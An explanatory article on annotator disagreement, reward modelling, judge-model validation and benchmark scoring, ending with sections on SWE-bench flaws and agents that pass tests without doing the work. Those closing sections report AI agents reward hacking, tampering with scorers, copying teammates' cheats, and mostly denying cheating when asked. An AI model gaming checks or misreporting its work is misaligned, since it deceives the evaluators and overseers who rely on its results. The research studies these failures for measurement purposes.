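The reward models were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. A probability of 0.798 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.37, more than three times the gap for a 60/40 split. Training on every label lowered the model's confidence on all pairs but didn't help it distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the majority-label model and the judge were both slightly less decisive on divided pairs than on agreed ones (0.722 against 0.751 for the model, and 57% against 65% for the judge).

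The judge also favoured particular policies. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which only one answer was a refusal, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Of the 50 most divisive prompts found in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge favoured complying every time. In six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and it lost five times. A developer with good reasons for having its chatbot refuse or ask for clarification in such cases would lose points for it.

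As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. Two rewards less than 0.5 apart count as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 apart as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 apart as a significant one. They trained the model to match the share of annotators in each band. On MultiPref, it was 66.4% accurate, compared with 66.3% for the majority-label model. When comparing a pair of answers that strongly divided annotators with another pair, it ranked the first as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the majority-label model and 50% for guessing.

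They recommend using such models to find divisive prompts and remove them from general benchmarks. A detector that gets the order wrong nearly four times in ten would also flag many ordinary prompts. Removing divisive prompts also means the benchmark no longer covers the requests people disagree about.

### Agreement rates in recent data

On matters of taste, two people often agree only slightly more than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56.0% agreement on which of two arguments is more persuasive, and *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports 59.4% on which of two generated videos is better.

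Like repeat rates, these figures limit how high a model can score. With two options and an agreement rate of r, a model can be expected to match a single annotator at most (1 + √(2r − 1))/2 of the time, which is 67% for the arguments and 72% for the videos. The judge model in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, which is possible because a majority is easier to predict than one person.

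*TASTE* (2026) computes a similar limit for graphic design, using panels of five designers. On average, 74.1% of the panel sided with its majority, so a model that always named the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen designer 74.1% of the time. (The paper describes this as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. That isn't quite the same, because a designer on the winning side of a three-to-two split faces a two-to-two tie.)

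People agree much more when one answer is clearly better. When *IsoVRBench* deliberately made one video worse, for instance by using a weaker generator, people picked the better one 84% to 100% of the time. In *DualEval* (2026), the stronger of two reward models predicted the human winner on 87.5% of 120 maths pairs and 74.2% of 376 general ones. An accuracy of 74% may therefore be close to the best possible for graphic design but poor for maths.

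### Averaging out disagreement

Many developers treat disagreement as noise around one true preference. On this assumption, if each annotator independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority vote of five annotators is right 84% of the time.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to rate each pair of answers from −3 to 3, depending on which was better and by how much. They kept the three most similar ratings and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero, because such labels might add noise to training. Weighted kappa, which gives large disagreements more weight, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the last. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered outliers and large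 disagreements in the same way and report 0.890 for 40,476 pairs. They reason that a large disagreement means the task was too subjective or annotators missed something important.

The filtered figures are weak evidence of how much people agree. If five annotators each tossed a coin to choose between +2 and −2, at least three ratings would always match. The three most similar ratings would therefore agree perfectly, and kappa would be 1.

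A better argument for filtering is that conflicting labels can damage a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* led more than 140 others on the RewardBench benchmark in October 2024, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. RewardBench also doesn't test whether a model can detect disagreement between people, and many of its pairs have a clear winner, such as a correct solution paired with an incorrect one.

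Majority labels from small panels also depend on which annotators happen to be chosen. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the majority of three annotators favours A 65% of the time, and the majority of five does so 68% of the time. The label is therefore the less popular answer in about a third of cases. Adding annotators reduces the effect of independent mistakes, but it does not reduce differences in taste. With 101 annotators, the majority would favour A about 98% of the time, but 40% of people would still prefer B.

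### Soft labels and reward distributions

With a soft label, the developer preserves the split by training the reward model on the fraction of annotators who preferred A, such as 0.6, instead of recording only that A won. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent this split only by shrinking the reward gap, so it cannot distinguish firm disagreement from two answers of nearly equal quality.

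Neither soft nor majority labels did consistently better in their tests. With HelpSteer3 data, soft labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (79.4% against 77.7%). With MultiPref data, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), but soft labels gave higher accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%).

A Gaussian reward model instead gives each answer a mean reward r and a spread s. The probability that A wins is

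Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If every mean and every spread doubles, all these probabilities stay the same, so picks alone can't determine how large the spreads are. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per answer solve the problem. The labels record whether the answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one.

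Suppose the bars are at −1 and +1. An answer with an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A second answer with chances of 69% and 31% also has a mean of 0, but its spread is 2, so opinions of it vary more.

In one version of their experiment, a language model supplied these extra labels. With MultiPref, this raised accuracy on RewardBench to 80.4%, but accuracy on PPE-P was 58.2%, slightly below that of soft labels. The extra labels also include the language model's ratings of each answer's quality, which could explain much of the gain on RewardBench even if the method doesn't represent human disagreement any better.

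A bell curve has only one peak, so it represents divided opinion poorly. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that 24% of HelpSteer2 answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Their reward model generates ratings the way diffusion policies generate robot actions, so it can represent several peaks. It predicted separate peaks for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of answers whose human ratings differed by at most one point, so it often predicts a division that the annotators didn't show. For correctness, the distribution of ratings across all answers fitted the human ratings better than the model did on two of three measures, even though that distribution doesn't depend on an answer's content.

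Predicting a separate distribution of ratings for each answer also loses the correlation between the ratings. Suppose 60% of people rate A high and B low, and 40% do the reverse. A model that predicts both distributions perfectly but draws the two ratings independently will give A and B the same rating 48% of the time, although nobody in this population does.

The developer still has to decide how to use the distribution. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, 60% of people give one answer a 4 and the rest give it a 0, while everyone gives another answer a 2. The divisive answer has the higher mean (2.4 against 2), but subtracting 0.4 standard deviations for disagreement lowers its score to 1.6, below the other answer's 2. *Diffusion Reward Models* also tests this rule, but uses the mean to train chatbots, which turns the distribution back into a single number.

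Using several reward models avoids some of these losses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward functions, each internally consistent, that together reproduce the split among annotators. With five functions, three could favour A and two B.

| Method | What it keeps from a 60/40 split | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A won | That anyone chose B |
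| Soft label with Bradley-Terry | The 60% share | Whether people lean slightly or hold firm opposing views |
| Gaussian reward | A mean and a spread per answer | Separate camps, and the scale if there are only picks |
| Reward distribution with several peaks | Separate camps for each answer | Whether the people who like A dislike B |
| Several reward functions | Opposing views across both answers | Rare views, and who holds which view |

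### Groups with different standards

Some researchers argue that a single label can't represent groups that judge by different standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't resolve. Averaging two coherent approaches may produce one that no expert would recommend, just as averaging the paths of drivers who pass an obstacle on the left and on the right can produce a path into the obstacle.

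*NUTMEG* (2025) estimates each annotator's competence together with the consistent differences between groups, to separate those differences from careless labelling. This requires knowing each annotator's group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* avoids predefined groups because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

Jha compared the screened experts in MultiPref with its ordinary crowdworkers. In 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. Panels of two can produce this result by chance, even if the groups don't differ. If all four people came from one population that split 82/18 on every pair, the two panels would choose opposite winners in about 9% of the pairs where both were unanimous.

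Three judge models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. Jha does not determine the cause. The pattern could come from a real difference in standards or from greater consistency among crowdworkers.

These differences largely cancelled out when Jha averaged over many pairs. Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref identically. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one chatbot would change places if there were ten spread over the same range of scores.

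### When a split means both answers are acceptable

Disagreement between annotators doesn't prove that both answers are acceptable. One HelpSteer2 user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a group in number theory. One answer named Pollard's rho algorithm and the other named the sieve of Eratosthenes. Neither algorithm finds a generator, so annotators who split on this pair were choosing between two wrong answers.

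Sometimes both answers are valid. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to show that choosing a single winner hides whether the losing answer was also valid.

In one study, 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same outcome on about 80% of prompts. The result shows that people often accept more than one answer, but it is weak evidence that they agree about particular answers.

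Medical questions provide clearer cases of error. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check chatbot answers section by section. They then sent 834 sections to medical experts and fact-checkers, mostly because the first annotators had disagreed or because GPT-5 had flagged a possible error. In 70% of comparisons between a first annotator and a medical expert on these sections, the annotator had passed a section where the expert found an error. In 3%, the annotator had marked an error where the expert found none. Both rates would be much lower in a random sample of sections, but the annotators clearly missed errors more often than they raised false alarms. If most annotators miss an error, a majority vote overrules any who noticed it.

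Unanimous agreement didn't guarantee correctness either, since 389 of the 834 sections were included only because GPT-5 had flagged them. Expert review didn't resolve every case, as two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes choose without having an underlying preference, so a disagreement can reflect neither an error nor a difference in values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels and treats other variation as legitimate. This can catch annotators who contradict themselves, but not those who consistently believe something false.

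A 60/40 split between annotators produces a reward gap of 0.405 whether they disagree about an answer's length or about a wrong drug dose. A reviewer can check the dose against a reliable reference, but no reference gives the right length. For length, an evaluator would learn more by asking whether each answer is good enough than by asking which is better.

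## Tests of ratings that accept more than one answer

To build a set of acceptable answers for a judgement task, evaluators can ask each rater to mark every answer that seems reasonable, have a panel rate each possible answer separately, or have experts write criteria that any good answer must meet. Annotators do something similar when they mark several valid actions on a phone screen, but people disagree more about whether a comment is toxic than about whether a button opens the search page.

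### Two raters with the same opinion

Suppose a moderator asks two people whether the comment "Only an idiot would park there" is toxic. The instructions don't specify whether general insults count or only insults aimed at a particular person. Both people think the comment is toxic under the first reading and not toxic under the second. In a forced choice, where each must pick exactly one option, one may answer "toxic" and the other "not toxic" even though they hold the same opinion. If they may mark every option they consider reasonable, both will mark both. The options a rater marks are that rater's response set.

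Forced choice can also hide a difference between raters. A third rater who is sure the comment is toxic gives the same forced answer as the first but has a different response set.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model how a rater arrives at an answer:

1. The rater has a set of options that they would consider reasonable after careful thought. People with different sets really do read the item or the instructions differently.
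2. The rater may overlook one of these options or add a wrong one, which is rater error.
3. In a forced choice, the rater picks one option from the resulting set.

In symbols, O = F E θ, where O is the distribution of forced answers, F contains the probabilities of picking each option from each set, E contains the probabilities that an error changes one set into another, and θ lists the share of raters with each possible set.

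Suppose that 40 of 100 raters consider only "not toxic" reasonable, 30 consider only "toxic" reasonable, and 30 accept both. If raters must choose one answer, about 45 will answer "toxic" if those who accept both toss a coin, 60 if they all prefer to be cautious, and 30 if they all prefer to be lenient. Rater error has a separate effect. If raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable, and three of those who accept both overlook the toxic reading, the number who mark "toxic" falls from 60 to 57, regardless of how those three would have answered in a forced choice.

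The forced answers alone can't show which answers each rater considers reasonable. A result of 45 to 55 could come from these raters, or from 100 people who each consider only one answer reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers reveal the response sets only if every possible set has its own option. Adding "maybe" to a yes-or-no task meets this condition if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever they consider both answers reasonable.

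The model assumes that people with the same response set for an item all have the same probability of picking a given option. That would be wrong if, for instance, parents who were unsure chose "toxic" more often than other unsure people.

### Choosing a judge model by its forced answers

Developers often choose a judge model by how well its forced-choice answers agree with people's. An example from Guerdan and colleagues, adapted here to toxicity, shows how this can select the wrong judge. The percentages for a judge model describe its repeated ratings of the same comment.

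| | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced answer is "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Judge Z's forced answers match the human distribution exactly, but it accepts "toxic" every time, while people accept it 60% of the time. Judge W has the same response sets as people. It looks worse only because it answers "not toxic" when both options are reasonable, while people answer "toxic".

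Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the share of response sets that include each option. For people, these shares are 50% for "not toxic" and 60% for "toxic". Judge W has the same shares, so its squared error is 0. Judge Z's shares are 40% and 100%, which gives 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. (The preprint gives 0.01 because it lists Judge Z's second share as 60%, but the ranking is the same.)

The researchers tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered toxic comments, the logical relation between statements, news summaries and chatbot replies. Each model rated the items ten times in each format. The researchers then used each kind of agreement to choose a judge, and measured how well that judge would do in two uses. The first was content filtering, where they counted how often the judge made the same keep-or-remove decision as people. The second was estimating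 how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are toxic.

The human data contained only forced answers, so the researchers simulated the response sets. They varied β, the probability that someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. If 20% of people call a comment toxic when forced to choose and β is 0.3, then 44% (20% + 0.3 × 80%) consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. A moderator who removes comments once 40% of people accept that label would remove this one, although only 20% chose it.

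On the toxicity task, Mistral Small's filtering decisions matched people's most closely, but it ranked seventh of eight models by forced-choice agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by that measure, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. In the published version, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report losses of up to 31%. Guerdan's code page gives a milder example, in which the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth by forced-choice agreement.

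The mismatch didn't appear on one of the logic tasks, where both methods chose the same judge for estimating how common a property was. But on the summary fluency task, choosing a judge by forced answers added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The judges also differed widely in how they handled doubt on that task, with their estimated β values ranging from 0.1 to 0.53.

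These results show how large the loss could be, but not how large it usually is. The researchers never asked people for response sets, so the true β is unknown. For the toxicity task, they also selected comments with low agreement, where a second reasonable answer is more likely than in ordinary moderation. And they defined the correct filtering decision by response sets, which favours any measure based on response sets. They defend this definition by arguing that whoever uses the judge should decide what to do with doubtful cases. A moderator for a children's forum may want to remove every comment that many people could reasonably call toxic, while a newspaper may want to keep most of them.

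Evaluators who already have forced answers can ask some raters for both a forced answer and a response set, then estimate β from the pairs. According to the main text, 100 simulated pairs were enough to choose almost as well as with full response sets, though the appendix describes using 200. If 100 people answered "not toxic" and the true β were 0.3, the estimate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points.

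If no such pairs are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of forced answers instead of only the majority answer. Their advice on how to do this is inconsistent. In the main text, they favour KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that depends on which one comes first, and recommend a particular order. In an appendix caption, they describe that order as performing poorly, and on the code page they recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence instead.

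### Incomplete and overly wide sets

Even when a response set can include both answers to a yes-or-no question, raters may overlook a reasonable reading. This error changes which of two judges is closer to the human figure only if it moves that figure past the midpoint between the judges' figures. Suppose 65% of people would accept "toxic" after careful thought, and two judges accept it 50% and 75% of the time. The second judge is closer. If raters overlook enough toxic readings to lower the human figure to 60%, it falls below the midpoint of 62.5% and the first judge becomes closer. If the judges' figures were 20% and 60%, the same error wouldn't change the ranking, because the midpoint would be 40%.

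Guerdan and colleagues simulated 50 judges and found that rater error had little effect on rankings based on response sets. But the simulated judges' mistakes were unrelated to the raters'. A real judge model trained on human labels may miss the same readings as the raters, which would make it look better than it is.

For open-ended questions, the set of accepted answers is almost never complete, since raters can only mark answers that someone has shown them. Even a short list of options can require many ratings. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, and Guerdan and colleagues reduced such scales to two options because they had only eight ratings per item. They expect marking several options to be easier than forced choice on simple tasks and harder on tasks with many options, but they didn't measure this.

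Accepting a wide set of answers also rewards mediocre ones. If all raters accept both a brilliant explanation and a merely adequate one, a system that always gives the adequate one gets full marks. The code page addresses a related worry, that raters will mark everything, by arguing that forcing them to choose only hides their uncertainty. That is a good reason not to rely on forced choice alone, but it doesn't help to separate two answers that everyone accepts. Asking raters to mark every acceptable answer and then their favourite would record their preference without hiding their uncertainty.

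### Credit by share of a panel

A partial-credit key gives each answer a score equal to the share of a panel that chose it. Suppose ten panel members each choose their favourite answer to a question and mark every answer they find acceptable.

| Answer | Chose it | Find it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

B scores 0.3 under the key, although nine of the ten panel members accept it. An answer's score is the probability that it matches the answer of a panel member picked at random. Partial credit therefore removes the element of chance in who provided the reference, but it still favours popular answers, as exact match does. Dividing every score by 0.6, so that A gets full marks, raises B to 0.5 and doesn't change the order.

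A key based on acceptance would instead give A 1.0, B 0.9 and C 0.1. With either key, we can't tell whether the one person who chose C made a slip or picked a good answer that the other nine failed to appreciate.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses this kind of partial credit to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one annotator at a time, then scores both the model and that annotator by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same answer. If the others answered A, A and B, an answer of A scores two thirds and an answer of B scores one third.

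They next count how often the model scores at least as high as the person, and how often the person scores at least as high as the model. The model beats that annotator if its figure is significantly above the person's figure minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. A model that beats at least half of the annotators passes the test. (For numerical ratings, the test uses distance from the other annotators' ratings instead of the share who agree.)

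Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting, but the results depended heavily on the task. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. For ratings of news summaries, no model passed until the researchers put four rated examples in the prompt, after which two did. The examples brought the models' ratings closer to the way these annotators used the scale, so some of the earlier failures may have had little to do with how well the models judged summaries.

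MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot conversations, shows how much the test depends on the size of the panel. GPT-4o did at least as well as the left-out expert on 77% of items but beat none of the experts, partly because ties count for both sides. The dataset averages only 2.05 annotators per item, so leaving one out usually leaves one person to compare with, and the partial credit again measures only agreement with a single demonstrator.

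Members of a panel can also share a mistake. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with fixed options, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score. It would get that score even if the majority were always wrong. A model that missed the same errors as Cecil and Freedman's medical annotators could therefore do well on this test.

### Replacing one rating in each panel

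The alternative annotator test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. For each item, it draws several human ratings at random and replaces one with the model's. It then compares agreement within the all-human panels to agreement within the mixed panels, using a score that corrects for chance, as kappa does. It repeats this on many random samples of the items to estimate how much of the difference could be luck.

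The model passes if disagreement in the mixed panels is reliably less than 10% higher than in the human panels. For example, if agreement in the human panels is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. A 10% increase would raise disagreement to 0.44, so agreement in the mixed panels must be reliably above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

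In many of the passing cases, the model increased agreement, which can happen because it ignores a minority. Suppose 80% of people give one answer to each question and the other 20%, always the same people, give the opposite answer, with "yes" as the majority answer half the time. Chance-corrected agreement among people is 0.36. If a model that always gives the majority answer replaces one rating in each panel of three, agreement rises to 0.52. The model passes easily although it contradicts the minority on every question.

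Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest running the test separately within each group whose views matter, though someone still has to choose those groups. They designed the main test for tasks where researchers want one shared answer per item, and they advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2.

### Medical actions rated one at a time

In medicine, a panel can judge each possible action without first choosing one correct plan. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, three physicians, including at least two specialists, independently rated the options in each case. They rated appropriateness on a nine-point scale, based on whether the expected benefits outweighed the expected harm, and also rated how severe the harm could be. Two treatment plans with no actions in common can therefore both score well, and a plan that resembles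 the usual one can score badly if it adds a dangerous drug.

The physicians provided 12,747 ratings. The study reports 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate options, counting ratings as concordant if they fell within a three-point range. Three people rating at random would fall within such a range only about 19% of the time. Some of the agreement may still come from easy cases, because a list with many obviously good or bad actions will produce high concordance even if the panel disagrees about the difficult ones.

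The benchmark rates an action as severely harmful only if all three physicians do, and otherwise lowers the rating by one level. This protects a model from one unusually strict rater, but it can also hide real danger. If each physician independently recognised a severe harm 80% of the time, all three would recognise it only 51% of the time.

The physicians were told to ignore financial and system-level harm. An expensive test with a tiny medical benefit could therefore count as appropriate, even though a hospital would have good reason not to order it. The set of accepted answers is again wide, here because of a decision about which harms count. Ratings of medical harm alone would not penalise the heavy spending on tests that Nori and colleagues found in one model.

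A different panel may also give different ratings. For *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels scored answers about hospital cases, and a second set of panels rescored 30 of the cases. A jury of language models also scored 300 case diagnoses. The table gives the rank correlation of the second panels' scores and the jury's scores with the original panels' scores.

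| What they scored | Second human panels | Model jury |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Safety | 0.29 | 0.52 |

With 30 cases, the 0.40 for the main diagnosis has a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.66, so the gap between the columns is uncertain. The gap is also much smaller on weighted kappa, which measures whether the scores themselves agree. For safety, the jury had a kappa of 0.33 and the second panels 0.32. But the human figures are low on both measures, so a model's score on such a benchmark could depend a lot on which physicians were available. The jury's closeness to the original panels also doesn't show that those panels were right.

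### Written criteria

An answer can meet written criteria even if nobody has listed it. For example, if a criterion requires a warning about a drug interaction, any answer that clearly gives that warning meets it, regardless of its wording or what else it recommends.

Who writes the criteria matters as much as who is on the panel. For *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), a committee agreed on 30 criteria in three rounds and weighted each from 1 to 5 by clinical risk. The committee consisted of seven senior clinicians, three experts in medical data and two specialists in language models. It included no patients, and the clinicians' specialties included oncology and psychiatry but not paediatrics or cardiology. Listing the members clearly at least lets readers see what the committee might have overlooked.

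*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that search and summarise medical research. Its developer drafted the criteria from the findings of systematic reviews published by Cochrane, a medical evidence organisation, and that version used no physicians' decisions. The developer states that the benchmark measures agreement with Cochrane's conclusions. Criteria taken from one review can therefore have the same problem as a single demonstrator, because an agent that finds newer evidence and reaches a better conclusion could lose points.

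Adding up scores across criteria can also hide a serious fault. Suppose physicians score answers from 0 to 3 on eight criteria, including safety. An answer that gets 0 for safety and 3 on everything else totals 21 of 24 points. An answer that gets 2 on every criterion totals only 16, even though it may be the only one a doctor would let a patient read. Requiring a minimum safety score before counting the other criteria would prevent this.

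Developers often use a judge model to apply the criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark in which physicians score medical answers on eight criteria of this kind, recommends checking a judge model against physicians on each criterion separately. A judge may recognise missing facts as reliably as a physician but be poor at recognising unsafe treatments. Its overall agreement with physicians could still be high if most of the criteria concern facts.

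## Scoring by outcome in current benchmarks

An evaluator can check what the system achieved instead of rating its answers. Closed-loop driving scores do this by counting completed routes and collisions. For phone and computer tasks, a program usually inspects the final state of the app. If the task was to add a contact, the program checks the contact list for the right name and number after the agent stops, regardless of which buttons it pressed. For code, the evaluator runs tests. For work that no program can check, such as a report or a design, people judge the finished product. Blind judging, in which they don't know whether a person or an AI system made the product, keeps their opinion of AI from influencing the verdict.

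### From matching text to running tests

Early evaluations of generated code scored agreement by measuring how much text a program shared with a programmer's solution. They often used BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts shared runs of words. If the task is to average a list of numbers and the programmer wrote `sum(xs) / len(xs)`, changing `/` to `*` makes the program wrong but alters only one character. The correct library call `mean(xs)` shares much less text with the programmer's solution.

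A unit test runs a small part of a program on chosen inputs and checks the result. If the inputs are 2, 4 and 9 and the correct result is 5, the library call passes and the multiplication fails. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests that OpenAI released in 2021, helped make this the usual method.

Someone still has to write the tests. This is slow for realistic problems in large programs, so benchmark developers turned to tests that programmers had already written.

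### Tests from one programmer's change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue, which is a bug report or request, with the change that a programmer made to resolve it. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the change, then writes its own change, which must pass two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other set already passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, to check that the model's change hasn't broken other parts of the program.

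The tests for each SWE-bench problem accompany one accepted change, so they can require details of that programmer's solution. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 of those problems became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many faults remained in the benchmark. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the audited problems to be seriously flawed.

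| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, a user of the Python tool pylint asked for its class diagrams to show type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer's solution included a new function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the user's request, but the tests import the function by name, so a working solution that calls it anything else fails before the tests start.

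Another problem comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The programmer's change fixed three issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%. The audit doesn't give an error rate for the other 362 problems. Their tests are probably less likely to reject good solutions, because o3 solved these problems consistently. But the tests could still accept bad code, and an audit of frequently failed problems would tend to miss this because such tests are easy to pass.

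Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, including 31 that OpenAI counted for GPT-5.2. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems.

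A model that remembers the accepted change has an advantage over an equally good programmer who has never seen it, because the model knows which names the tests expect. Part of the outcome score therefore goes back to measuring agreement with that change. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

### Work that passes but shouldn't

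Tests can also be too lenient. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, couldn't revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on their ability.

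The identity V = M + U − E also works for tests if M is the share of tasks passed, U the share of tasks where a good solution fails, and E the share where a bad solution passes. Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks and maintainers would reject half of those solutions. Then E is 30%, and V, the share of acceptable work, is 30% plus U. The two kinds of error may partly cancel out in the total, but the agent still gets credit for bad solutions.

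Many of those rejected changes may have been honest attempts. An agent can also pass by reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

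| Model | Share of runs with cheating, as measured by Gray Swan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large could easily change a ranking. Suppose two models each pass 70% of a benchmark's tasks, and every run with cheating passes. If one model cheats in 0.8% of its runs and the other in 50.9%, the first passes 69.2% of tasks honestly and the second 19.1%. But Gray Swan's rates can't simply be subtracted from scores on other benchmarks, because some tasks offer fewer ways to cheat and crossing a boundary doesn't always help an agent pass.

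How often agents cheat also depends on what they know about the check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. An evaluator who tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

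Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable way to detect cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Efroni considers both human inspectors and judge models potentially unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This method reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but reveals little about shortcuts the evaluator hasn't thought of.

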